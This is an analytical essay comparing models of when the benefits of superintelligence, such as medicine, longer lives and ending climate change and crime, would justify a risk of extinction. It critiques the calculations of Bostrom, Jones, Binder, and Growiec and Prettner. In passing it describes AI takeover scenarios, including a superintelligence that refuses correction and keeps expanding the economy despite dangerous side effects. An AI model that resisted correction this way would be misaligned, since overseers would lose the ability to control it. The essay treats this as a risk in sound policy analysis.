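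Ord may have overestimated the danger from AI, and *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that it is much smaller than he says. But even if his estimate were ten times too high, the AI risk would still be ten times the climate risk. The two would be about equal only at the sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent for AI, and people that sceptical about AI catastrophe may well give a lower figure for climate catastrophe too. Governments can also reduce the climate risk by cutting emissions, without building a superintelligence. Averting extinction from climate change therefore can't by itself justify the risk of building one.

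Removing several threats at once would reduce the total risk much more. If that total is 1 in 6 and AI accounts for 1 in 10, the other dangers together come to about 7 per cent. An AI that eliminated all of them would not quite offset a 10 per cent risk of its own, but it would more than offset Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent. Asteroids and climate change contribute very little to that 7 per cent. The risk from engineered pandemics is much larger, at about 1 in 30, and AI could increase it by helping someone design a virus.

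The strongest benefits of superintelligence may come from medicine rather than from preventing extinction. About 60 million people die every year, mostly from disease. If a superintelligence prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save six million lives a year, 24 times the number of people the World Health Organization expects climate change to kill each year. Medicine is therefore a better argument for building one than climate change is.

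## When would the benefits justify the risk?

The benefits of superintelligence could justify some risk of catastrophe, but calculations of the highest acceptable risk range from well under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. They use simple mathematical models that differ mainly in how they value long lives, extra wealth and future generations. On the figures used below, ending climate change and crime would justify a risk of a few per cent at most. Curing ageing could justify a much higher risk, provided that only people alive today are counted.

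### The risk of waiting

Delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed to background risk, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe from causes other than AI, while building it carries a one-time transition risk. Binder published a model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom (2026) describes the model as minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the background risk for good, that a misaligned one would kill everyone, and that nothing matters except reaching the good outcome.

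Let *m* be the background risk of extinction each year and *P* the chance that a machine built at time *t* would be aligned. Humanity lasts until then with probability e^(−*mt*), so the chance of success is

*P* × e^(−*mt*)

A year of waiting gives researchers time to raise *P*, but it also carries a background risk, *m*, that people will not survive the year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in *P* is larger than *m*, and the best time to build is when the two are equal. Suppose *P* is 80 per cent and another year of research would raise it to 82 per cent. That is a proportional increase of 2.5 per cent, so people should wait unless *m* is above 2.5 per cent a year.

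Now suppose the transition risk, *x* = 1 − *P*, falls by a proportion *r* each year. *P* then rises by *rx* a year, and setting *rx*/(1 − *x*) equal to *m* gives the highest risk worth taking:

*x* = *m*/(*m* + *r*)

If the transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this limit is about 1 per cent for a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and about 9 per cent for a background risk of 1 per cent a year. If the transition risk is 20 per cent today, people should wait about 30 years in the first case and about 8 in the second. Ord's estimates for all dangers except AI come to roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a limit of 0.7 per cent, below his estimate of 10 per cent for AI itself.

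The model depends heavily on the assumption that only a superintelligence can end the background risk. Any constant risk eventually destroys humanity, so if safety research stopped making progress (*r* = 0), the formula would allow a transition risk of up to 100 per cent. But people can make the world safer with treaties, vaccines and better-guarded laboratories. If they halved the background risk every 50 years, a risk that began at 0.1 per cent a year would add up to only about 7 per cent over all future time. In this model, building a machine with a 10 per cent risk of extinction would then never be worthwhile.

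Binder's model also leaves out individual deaths, including the roughly 1.8 billion that would occur during a 30-year wait.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that people use it, but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. They should keep using it until

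*v* = *g*/δ

where *g* is the extra growth, δ is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Here *g*/δ is 10, so the AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. When it reaches 10, they should switch the AI off.

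How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, Jones's measure of well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. This measure is 6 now and can never reach 7, so no amount of wealth could make life more than a sixth better.

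| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, people should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for 40 years of rapid growth. But if the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/δ would be 5, which is below today's *v*, and they should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risks for illustration, so his results are better evidence of how much the answer depends on the assumptions than of what the answer should be.

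People with higher incomes would also accept less risk. If γ is 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent for this growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 per cent.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In another version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI, and lets the AI reduce deaths from other causes. With γ at 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If the AI also halves mortality, that limit rises to 29 per cent. With γ at 3, halving mortality raises the limit from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent.

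Most of that increase comes from halving mortality, and the rest from faster growth. Jones assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year and that the value of future years falls by another 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of life at today's value. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. A gamble that offers 67 years if it succeeds and nothing if it fails is better than a certain 50 as long as the risk of failure is below 25 per cent.

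Once people are comfortable, extra money makes each year of life only slightly better, but extra years don't lose their value in the same way. With γ at 2, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent if death rates stayed the same.

Giving more weight to the distant future makes the gamble less attractive if the AI only makes people richer. But when Jones combined this extra weight with halved mortality, the highest justifiable risk rose to about 91 per cent. This was because he kept the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality made the population grow faster for ever, and he counted all the additional people. When he instead fixed the number of births each year, doubling life expectancy doubled the population once and justified a risk of up to 50 per cent.

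Both results depend on treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10 per cent of people dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this because the survivors of a plague could rebuild.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

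Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Building it now would raise life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The condition holds for any risk up to about 97 per cent. If the machine added only 20 years, 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

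Those two limits are Bostrom's. The others in this table come from changing his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone who survives gains a life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |
| The treatments take 20 years to arrive | 95% |
| Extra years gradually lose value (γ = 0.26, applied to years of life) | 93% |
| Only one person in ten receives the treatments | 77% |
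| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| Everyone gains only 20 years | 33% |

The discount rate makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away. Someone who cares even slightly less about each year than the one before gives almost no weight to the year 3000. Bostrom takes the 0.26 from research on health choices, but researchers can't have observed anyone choosing between an ordinary life and one of 1,400 years.

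The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death. Suppose a failed launch might instead condemn people to 1,400 years of servitude, with each year as bad as a normal year is good. Each percentage point of that risk would lower the acceptable risk of extinction by two points, so a 30 per cent chance of servitude would lower it from 97 to 37 per cent.

### When to launch

People can also wait for a safer machine, so the 97 per cent limit matters only if the choice is between now and never. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety research keeps lowering the transition risk. The best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

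(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death today, *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the transition risk falls. This is almost Binder's formula. But Bostrom's background risk is a person's chance of dying, 2.5 per cent a year, which is far higher than humanity's chance of extinction. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, he would therefore launch at a risk of about 19 per cent, while Binder's rule gives about 1 per cent when the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year.

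| Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it improves very fast, the machine is soon safe enough to launch. When safety improves by 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent lowers the launch point from 19 to 15 per cent, a much smaller effect than it has on the choice between launching now and never launching.

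Bostrom doubts that progress would be steady. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

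That advice is only as reliable as his guess about the rapid progress. A company under pressure might skip the pause, or the machine might already be dangerous while researchers tested it, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. Bostrom's model of safety testing doesn't include the danger during testing. Its tests are also weak, since a machine with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. The tests still help, because a decision-maker who sees several failures can wait longer than planned.

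The best launch date also differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, someone with 10 years left should accept a transition risk of about 48 per cent, but someone with 70 years left should accept only about 11 per cent. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally gain most from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. But someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would give more weight to children, who have not had theirs yet, and would wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less worth having mainly when people are ill or lonely.

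### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. The two economists compare the well-being of humanity in two futures: one without an AI takeover, in which the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year, and one in which an aligned AI runs an economy that grows by 30 per cent. If *W*₀ is total well-being in the slow-growing future and *W*ᴀ is total well-being in the fast-growing one, the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below

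1 − *W*₀/*W*ᴀ

This limit is 0.28 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent and γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic. It is 45 per cent with log utility and about 0.001 per cent with γ at 2. They also find that an AI certain to cause extinction eventually would be worth building only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

The very low limits depend heavily on an assumption about how well people live now. The published results imply that today's consumption is set at about 47,000 times the level at which life is just worth living. This looks like an income of about $47,000 a year compared with a minimum of $1 a year. With γ at 1.5, people at that level already have more than 99 per cent of the well-being that infinite wealth could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were instead 50 times the minimum, the limit would be about 9 per cent. The 47,000 ratio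 also helps to explain why Jones's limit with γ at 2 is thousands of times higher.

Their argument for spending more on safety is stronger because it holds even with log utility, which favours the gamble. People facing a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction should give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove it. In an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, this would mean reaching any given level of wealth about seven years later. Current spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of world consumption.

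A superintelligence might also remove other dangers, for instance by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. Growiec and Prettner agree that this would be a reason to build it, but argue that the risk from AI is probably several orders of magnitude larger than the background risk it could remove, and that AI could increase that background risk.

Growiec and Prettner's comparison needs care because people take the transition risk once but face the background risk every year. At Ord's estimates, a 10 per cent transition risk equals about 145 years of background risk. Whether removing the background risk is worth a 10 per cent transition risk depends on how much weight people give the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, removing it entirely justifies a one-off risk of at most 2.4 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, it justifies a risk of up to 27 per cent, if the only choices are to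 build now or never. Growiec and Prettner are therefore right if their preferred discount rate is used, but someone who used a much lower rate, accepted Ord's figures and ruled out waiting could reasonably disagree.

### What climate and crime would justify

None of these limits is specific to climate change or crime, but each model can be used to estimate what ending both would be worth. The World Health Organization estimates 250,000 climate deaths a year. Together with roughly 450,000 murders, these make up about 1.2 per cent of all deaths. A generous guess is that a world without climate damage or crime would also be 20 per cent richer.

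| Model | Benefit counted | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | No extinction from climate change or engineered pandemics | 0.3% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | No climate deaths or murders, and 20% more consumption | 1.7% |
| Bostrom | No climate deaths or murders | 1.2% |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 20% more consumption | 0.03% |

In Binder's model, ordinary crime has no weight because it can't end humanity. Nearly all of the 0.3 per cent comes from engineered pandemics, on the assumption that a criminal or terrorist would cause them. Preventing climate change alone would justify a risk of only about 0.01 per cent, using Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century.

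In Bostrom's model, removing 1.2 per cent of deaths lengthens the average remaining life from 40 years to about 40 and a half. This estimate understates the benefit, because many murder victims are young and many of those who die from climate change are children. It also leaves out harm that doesn't kill, such as assault or the loss of a home in a flood. If ending both problems also made life 5 per cent better, Bostrom's limit would rise to about 6 per cent.

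Growiec and Prettner also consider how a superintelligence could make climate change worse. An AI might begin with good goals but refuse correction, and keep expanding the economy after the side effects of growth had become dangerous. In one version of their model, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If the risk starts at zero and rises by 0.03 percentage points each year when growth is 30 per cent, humanity would last about 72 years on average, compared with 300 years at 1.75 per cent growth. But this version assumes that nobody does anything to reduce the danger, for instance by switching to cleaner energy.

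All the limits in the table would be lower if narrow tools or a machine that asks before acting could provide much of the same benefit, and higher if the superintelligent AI also cured most diseases.

### Ninety-seven deaths for three long lives

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also represent the share of the population that a launch kills. In his simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. With eight billion people alive, 7.76 billion would die so that 240 million could live for 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would consider this an improvement.

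A defender could answer that running a risk everybody shares is different from choosing victims. But the plan would still be monstrous if the survivors were chosen by lottery. Unlike extinction, it would also leave people who could have children and carry on what humanity had begun. If killing 97 per cent of people for certain is unacceptable, it is hard to see why a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone should be better.

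This objection applies to the timing model too. Launching at a 19 per cent risk would be equivalent to killing 1.5 billion people to give the rest much longer lives. Bostrom's more complex models make extra years less valuable to people who already have many, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He goes further in the abstract, writing that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a reader could easily take as advice.

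### People who don't exist yet

There is a serious argument for the person-affecting view. Someone who never exists can't miss being alive, and most people don't think a couple does wrong by having no children. Governments also spend far more on living citizens than on people who might be born centuries from now.

But suppose a drug would give everyone alive ten more healthy years and then leave the world without people. A strict version of this view, on which only the length and quality of existing lives matter, implies that everyone should take it. Most people would probably refuse, partly because they want their families, languages and countries to continue.

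In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom that most people's preferences extend well beyond their own well-being, and says that he himself cares about future generations. Bostrom does consider people who care about others, but argues that love for grandchildren, a reason to wait, roughly cancels out love for grandparents, a reason to move fast. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He also expects that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. He cites no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom has none showing that people would accept the risk either.

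Counting future people can reverse the decision. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that a superintelligence built now would prevent every death in those ten years. If we waited, about 600 million people would die, while the lower risk would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive now, so waiting would be a mistake on the person-affecting view. But if avoiding extinction would give humanity another 1,000 years with 130 million births a year, the lower risk would also protect an expected 1.3 billion future lives, and waiting would be right. This reasoning needs some limit, or a tiny reduction in risk would justify letting almost any number of living people die.

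### Longer lives without superintelligence

If doctors could slow ageing without a superintelligence, people would have less reason to risk building one. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, halving everyone's death rate would lower Bostrom's launch point from 19 to 10 per cent. Cutting the death rate by nine tenths would lower the launch point to under 2 per cent.

Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, most could expect to survive another 50 years of safety research, with no more risk of dying than they face over ten years today. He doesn't expect weaker AI to deliver such treatments quickly, because they would need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

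Those delays don't strengthen the case for superintelligence very much, because its treatments would also need trials and clinics. But his main calculations compare a superintelligence that transforms medicine with a world in which death rates stay the same. The fairer comparison is with the best medicine people could develop using narrower AI, and nobody knows how good that would be.

### Who takes the decision?

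A government or company may accept a higher risk than humanity should. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent a year, ten times the background risk of human extinction. By Binder's formula, it would launch a superintelligent AI once the transition risk fell to 9 per cent, while humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent. If several governments could each build one, the government willing to take the largest risk would probably launch first and decide for everyone.

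A safety technique could even do harm in this situation. Suppose the transition risk is 12 per cent and somebody publishes a method that halves it. The government then launches at 6 per cent instead of waiting almost three years for the risk to fall to 9. The method reduces the danger if nothing else would have changed during the wait, but increases it if the wait would have allowed time for a treaty that kept the machine switched off until the risk reached 1 per cent.

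Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company chiefs to decide whether to launch, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks. Their evidence is weak, since it comes from the leaders' public appearances and careers. But age alone could have a similar effect. A leader in their late seventies has about ten years left to live and, if they cared only about their own survival, would launch at a 48 per cent existential risk.

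Somebody would therefore have to restrain the most impatient. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading company uses its head start for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A lead of only a few months would allow only a short pause. Governments could enforce a longer one, but he warns that it might push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. He presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

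Häggström thinks the decision to build superintelligent AI needs consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports this demand, because surgeons ask their patients before a dangerous operation. Häggström complains, however, that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

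A worldwide vote on whether to launch a superintelligent AI would still impose the result on people who disagreed. If 60 per cent voted in favour, the other 3.2 billion would face the risk against their will, while a majority against would stop dying people who wanted to take the chance. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and too young to vote in almost any country, yet children have the most years to lose if a launch goes wrong.
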